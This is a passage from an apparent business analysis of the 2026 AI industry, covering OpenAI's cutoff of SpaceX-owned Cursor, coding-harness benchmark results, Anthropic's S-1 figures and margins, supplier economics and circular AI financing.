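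Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, one of its largest customers, under a clause allowing cancellation after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out supplying future models, including GPT-6 Astra. It said it could not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as an escalation of Altman's feud with Musk.

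*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers might still get around the cutoff by using their own API keys to reach OpenAI's models from Cursor, though not for features that depend on access through Cursor itself. Cursor also had a substitute in Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

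Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that the Cursor name had been dropped by 1 December, and observes that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Its continued access to rival models now depends on companies that compete with its owner. Anthropic has a reason to be careful, since it rents computing capacity from SpaceX.

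### What SpaceX paid for

Cursor's founders and investors did extremely well, and the quality of the harness probably helped. Tunguz cites a test by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 produced working code for 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.1% in Cursor and 87.2% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5's gain of about 26 points is unusual for two finished products, while Opus's gain of about 4 points is closer to the differences in the crossed experiments. Still, an independent company had at least matched the harnesses of both its suppliers.

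Cursor's sales are weaker evidence of what customers thought the harness was worth. With a margin of −20%, it would have had to charge 20% more just to cover its direct costs, and some customers would then have left for Claude Code or Codex.

The $60 billion is also hard to treat as the price of a harness. SpaceX paid in its own shares, which rose so much after April that Sacra estimates the cost fell from about 5% of the company to about 2%. The price was 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue at the time of the sale, but about 22 times the $2.7 billion reported in the spring. In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), PitchBook is sceptical of the deal and asks how much more SpaceX would have to invest before xAI could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. For a buyer trying to catch up, Cursor's users, data and engineers could be worth more than any profit from reselling tokens.

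SpaceX's first results after the sale are inconclusive. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, with no separate figure for Cursor. SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of that quarter. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would have brought in about $530 million in that time, roughly a tenth of the increase. The segment also includes computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google.

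Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has followed a similar course on a smaller scale. It bought what remained of Windsurf in July 2025, after OpenAI's purchase fell through and Google hired Windsurf's leaders. Sacra estimates Cognition's annualised revenue at $492 million in April 2026, less than a fifth of Cursor's that spring. The Information has reported booming growth and high cash burn. Cash burn includes spending on staff and research, so Cognition may still make a gross profit. Like Cursor, it has trained coding models on an open-weight base instead of relying entirely on suppliers.

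Both companies found plenty of customers without owning a frontier model. Neither has shown that it can earn a good margin by reselling one, and both turned to open weights to reduce their dependence on suppliers. Independent harness makers therefore have a strong interest in models becoming a commodity. But many of Cursor's customers still wanted the best closed models, whose makers could set the price, sell a competing harness and decide whether to supply Cursor.

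## Anthropic's accounts and the division of profit from chips to applications

Anthropic, one of the suppliers that Cursor paid, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next morning, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Share prices reflect hopes about the future, so the accounts are better evidence of what a leading model maker earns now.

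### Three quarters of 2026

The table combines figures from Sacra, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Some entries are differences between these figures.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
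| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, more than seven times the total for all of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still very fast.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The short-notice compute was priced much higher than what Anthropic pays under long contracts, and a premium of only about 13% would account for the entire loss. Without the donation charge, the company would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure, which excludes donations and pay in shares, puts its margin at 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Pay in shares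 is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the margin relevant to an investor is somewhere between 15% and the official −3%.

About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, so the net loss is a poor measure of the business. The notes entitle their holders to shares. When the shares rise in value, Anthropic owes more and must record the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

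### A high margin and a loss in the same quarter

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a panel discussion. At that margin, Anthropic spends 15 cents answering requests for every dollar customers pay. The margin excludes the cost of the compute Anthropic uses to train its next model and run experiments.

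| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Compute for serving customers (15% of revenue) | −2.5 |
| Left after serving customers | 14.4 |
| Other compute, presumably mostly training and research | −7.3 |
| Donation charge | −2.0 |
| Staff, sales and everything else | −5.7 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 |

SemiAnalysis made its estimate before the third-quarter figures came out, and expensive short-term compute may have lowered the margin since. If the margin was 75%, $1.7 billion would move from the research line to the serving line and the loss would stay the same. Estimates of "gross margin" therefore differ mainly in how much compute the analyst counts. If all of it counts, the margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) had estimated about 44% for the second quarter.

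A model maker whose products age as quickly as Anthropic's has to treat training as a cost of staying in business. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Without the $7.3 billion of other compute, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $6.8 billion in the quarter, but stopping training would also reduce its later revenue. If it kept only a fifth of its revenue once its newest models had aged and rivals had moved on, it would have $3.4 billion a quarter. After serving customers, it would have $2.9 billion left, about half of what it now spends on staff, sales and the rest. Keeping only a fifth is a harsh assumption, since some customers would surely stay with an older model if Anthropic released nothing newer.

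Growth also makes the accounts look worse than the underlying business. Research compute used in one quarter helps produce models that earn money in later quarters. On the same 85% assumption, research compute cost about $3.8 billion in the second quarter. Charging that amount, instead of $7.3 billion, against third-quarter revenue turns the $0.6 billion loss into a profit of $2.9 billion. This calculation works only if the larger third-quarter research budget leads to correspondingly larger sales later.

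### What a commodity business would report

If Claude had been a commodity in the third quarter, and Anthropic could have charged only 20% more than its estimated serving cost for the same usage, its revenue would have been about $3 billion instead of $17 billion, and its operating loss about $14.5 billion. Anthropic could not have kept up its research for long at those prices.

The filing does show price pressure, but on a much smaller scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced its growth by about a tenth.

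Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, but sales of a commodity can also rise sharply when the whole market is booming. The concentration of revenue in new models is stronger evidence that buyers do not regard models as interchangeable, since buyers who did would have had little reason to keep moving to Anthropic's latest ones. It also shows how quickly a model stops bringing in revenue.

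Why growth slowed is less clear. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a weak period for Anthropic's models, when users disliked several versions of Opus and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If so, customers do notice quality, and a company can lose its advantage within a quarter. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. One quarter of results isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Annualised revenue was $65 billion in July and, by Sacra's estimate, had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so demand had at least not stopped growing.

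Anthropic can't afford to be wrong about this, because it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure and roughly half of it before 2031. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027. If annualised revenue stayed at $80 billion, about $10 billion would be left for everything else, and staff, sales and other costs came to $5.7 billion in the third quarter alone. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Contracts for future sales came to only $13.8 billion, less than one quarter's revenue.

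The company does have room for error. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before it sold shares, and SemiAnalysis's panel noted that the company can leave some of its compute agreements at 90 days' notice. But Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion in main agreements in the October filing can't be cancelled. A company with fixed costs this large would suffer badly if rivals caught up and forced its prices down.

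### The same comparison for OpenAI

OpenAI's most recent full-year figures, for 2025, became public through a leak. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, or $1.60 per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic looked no healthier that year. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it lost $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Excluding that charge, it lost about $8 billion, or about $1.75 per dollar of revenue, though this is not exactly the measure used for OpenAI. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was 4 cents per dollar of revenue. This improvement happened while open-weight models were becoming much better and cheaper. An investor who accepted the commodity argument would have expected the opposite.

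Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, around 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Both methods are legitimate, but Anthropic's inflates its sales relative to OpenAI's, along with any margin calculated before deducting the cloud company's cut.

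SemiAnalysis's panel disagreed about OpenAI's prospects. One view was that a company without the best model would have to compete on price, with a lower market share and lower margins. Others thought that OpenAI's sales force, its long contracts and customers' habit of using several models would protect it. If the first view is right, the best model earns a premium and the rest are close to commodities, so any one company's profit is a poor guide to the industry's.

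### When one company owns the model and the harness

The accounts divide revenue by billing method, so they do not show how much Anthropic earns from harnesses. In the first nine months, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. A programmer can use Claude Code on a subscription or pay for each token, and a company that pays for tokens may be using Anthropic's harness, somebody else's or its own.

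InterCapital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was equivalent to about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in perhaps 13% of it. Customers buy the model and the harness together, so these figures don't show what they would have paid for either one alone.

Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, runs the harness for the customer at 8 cents per hour of active work, plus the usual charge for tokens. Eight cents also buys 4,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, or a few pages of text, and an agent can easily produce many times that in an hour. Anthropic evidently makes its money on the model and supplies the harness at a price few independent companies would want to match. Spolsky's essay describes this strategy of making a complement cheap.

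So even if more of an agent's ability came from its harness, the model companies could still keep the money. They have good reasons to own both the model and the harness. A developer can train a model in the harness it will sell. It also sees where real jobs fail, and can fix the problem in whichever part is easier to change. And it has the pricing advantage that reduced Cursor's margin.

The technical part of this case has limited support so far. Claude Code and the very simple mini-SWE-agent scored almost the same in Liu and Han's experiment, and Cursor outscored both Claude Code and Codex in the Endor Labs test. If training a model and harness together gave a large advantage, it should have shown up in these tests. The pricing advantage is easier to see.

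The main argument against integration is that customers want to choose between models. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which is better for a given task. These companies benefit from a harness that works with every model, but neither model company has much reason to build one that works equally well with its rival's models. Owning applications can also drive away customers who build their own. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI when Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

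Anthropic can probably absorb such losses. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue over the nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, and none provided more than 10%. The risk would grow if many software companies saw Anthropic as a competitor, because 74% of its revenue comes from 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year. Both arrangements survive for now, and integration has the advantage where customers are content with one company's models.

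### Chip makers and cloud companies

Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it took in during the third quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from 48 cents in the second. A chip shortage explains a good part of that, since Anthropic bought half of its compute on expensive short-term deals. The suppliers' gain may not last, because Anthropic expects to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and more supply would weaken the suppliers' position.

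Nvidia, which supplies chips, reported revenue of $57 billion and a gross margin of about 73% in the quarter to October 2025. At the same margin, its $82 billion of revenue in a quarter of early 2026 would have left about $60 billion after the cost of making its products, three and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Unlike the 85% margin SemiAnalysis gives for Anthropic, Nvidia's leaves large profits after research costs, because its research budget is small relative to its sales. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so not all of the money spent on chips goes to Nvidia.

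Cloud companies own expensive buildings and equipment, and their margins are lower. Amazon's cloud business earned an operating profit of $11.4 billion on $33 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2025, a margin of about 35%. At its full rate, SpaceX's contract to supply Anthropic with compute is worth $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, about half the revenue SpaceX's AI segment reported for the third quarter of 2026.

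Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover the cost of this infrastructure in under a month, based on a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so the real payback period must be far longer, though the deal may still be very profitable.

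### Money that goes in a circle

Some of these companies both trade with and invest in each other. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model maker, which spends it all on the cloud company's compute, and the cloud company then spends $6 billion of that on chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and the chip maker $6 billion, before any outside customer has paid for anything. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it was more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

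Amazon and Google both sell compute to Anthropic and own shares in it, so their reported profits also rise when its valuation does. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic stock because other investors had paid a higher price for shares. That gain is over four times the operating profit Amazon's cloud business made in the quarter cited above, and none of it came from sales to customers.

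The circle has become less important to Anthropic's day-to-day spending. In the first nine months of 2025, its operations used $2 billion of cash, so investors were paying part of its bills. A year later, customers' payments covered its running costs, including compute, with $6.6 billion left over. Some of those customers were themselves relying on investors' money, as Cursor did when it sold tokens at a loss. The long-term commitments are so much larger than current revenue that the suppliers' future sales depend on continued growth or new investment.

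### Gains to business users and consumers

Companies that buy AI report less profit from it than the companies that supply its chips. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Sceptics can reasonably question how long the other firms will keep paying for it.

Part of the answer may be that companies still spend too little on AI for its benefits to show. SemiAnalysis's panel put Anthropic's revenue from its Fortune 500 customers at less than 0.1% of those companies' total costs on average. A company with $10 billion of costs would be spending under $10 million. If it saved three times what it spent, the net gain would be under $20 million, or 0.2% of costs, and an ordinary change in wages or exchange rates could hide it. The survey also asks managers what they believe,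 and many firms don't measure the effect. These explanations will weaken as spending grows. If AI bills reach 2% or 3% of costs and the share is still 37%, it will be hard to argue that the benefits are too small to see.

Competition could also keep the benefits out of business users' profits permanently. A law firm that halves the time it takes to review a contract earns more at first, but once its rivals do the same, clients will expect lower fees and the saving will go to them.

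Company accounts don't include what consumers gain. If somebody pays $20 a month for a subscription that is worth $50 to them, the seller records the $20 but not the extra $30 of value. When price cuts cost Anthropic $600 million, its customers kept that money. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Somebody who uses the free version to understand a medical letter adds almost nothing to OpenAI's revenue, however much the answer is worth to them.
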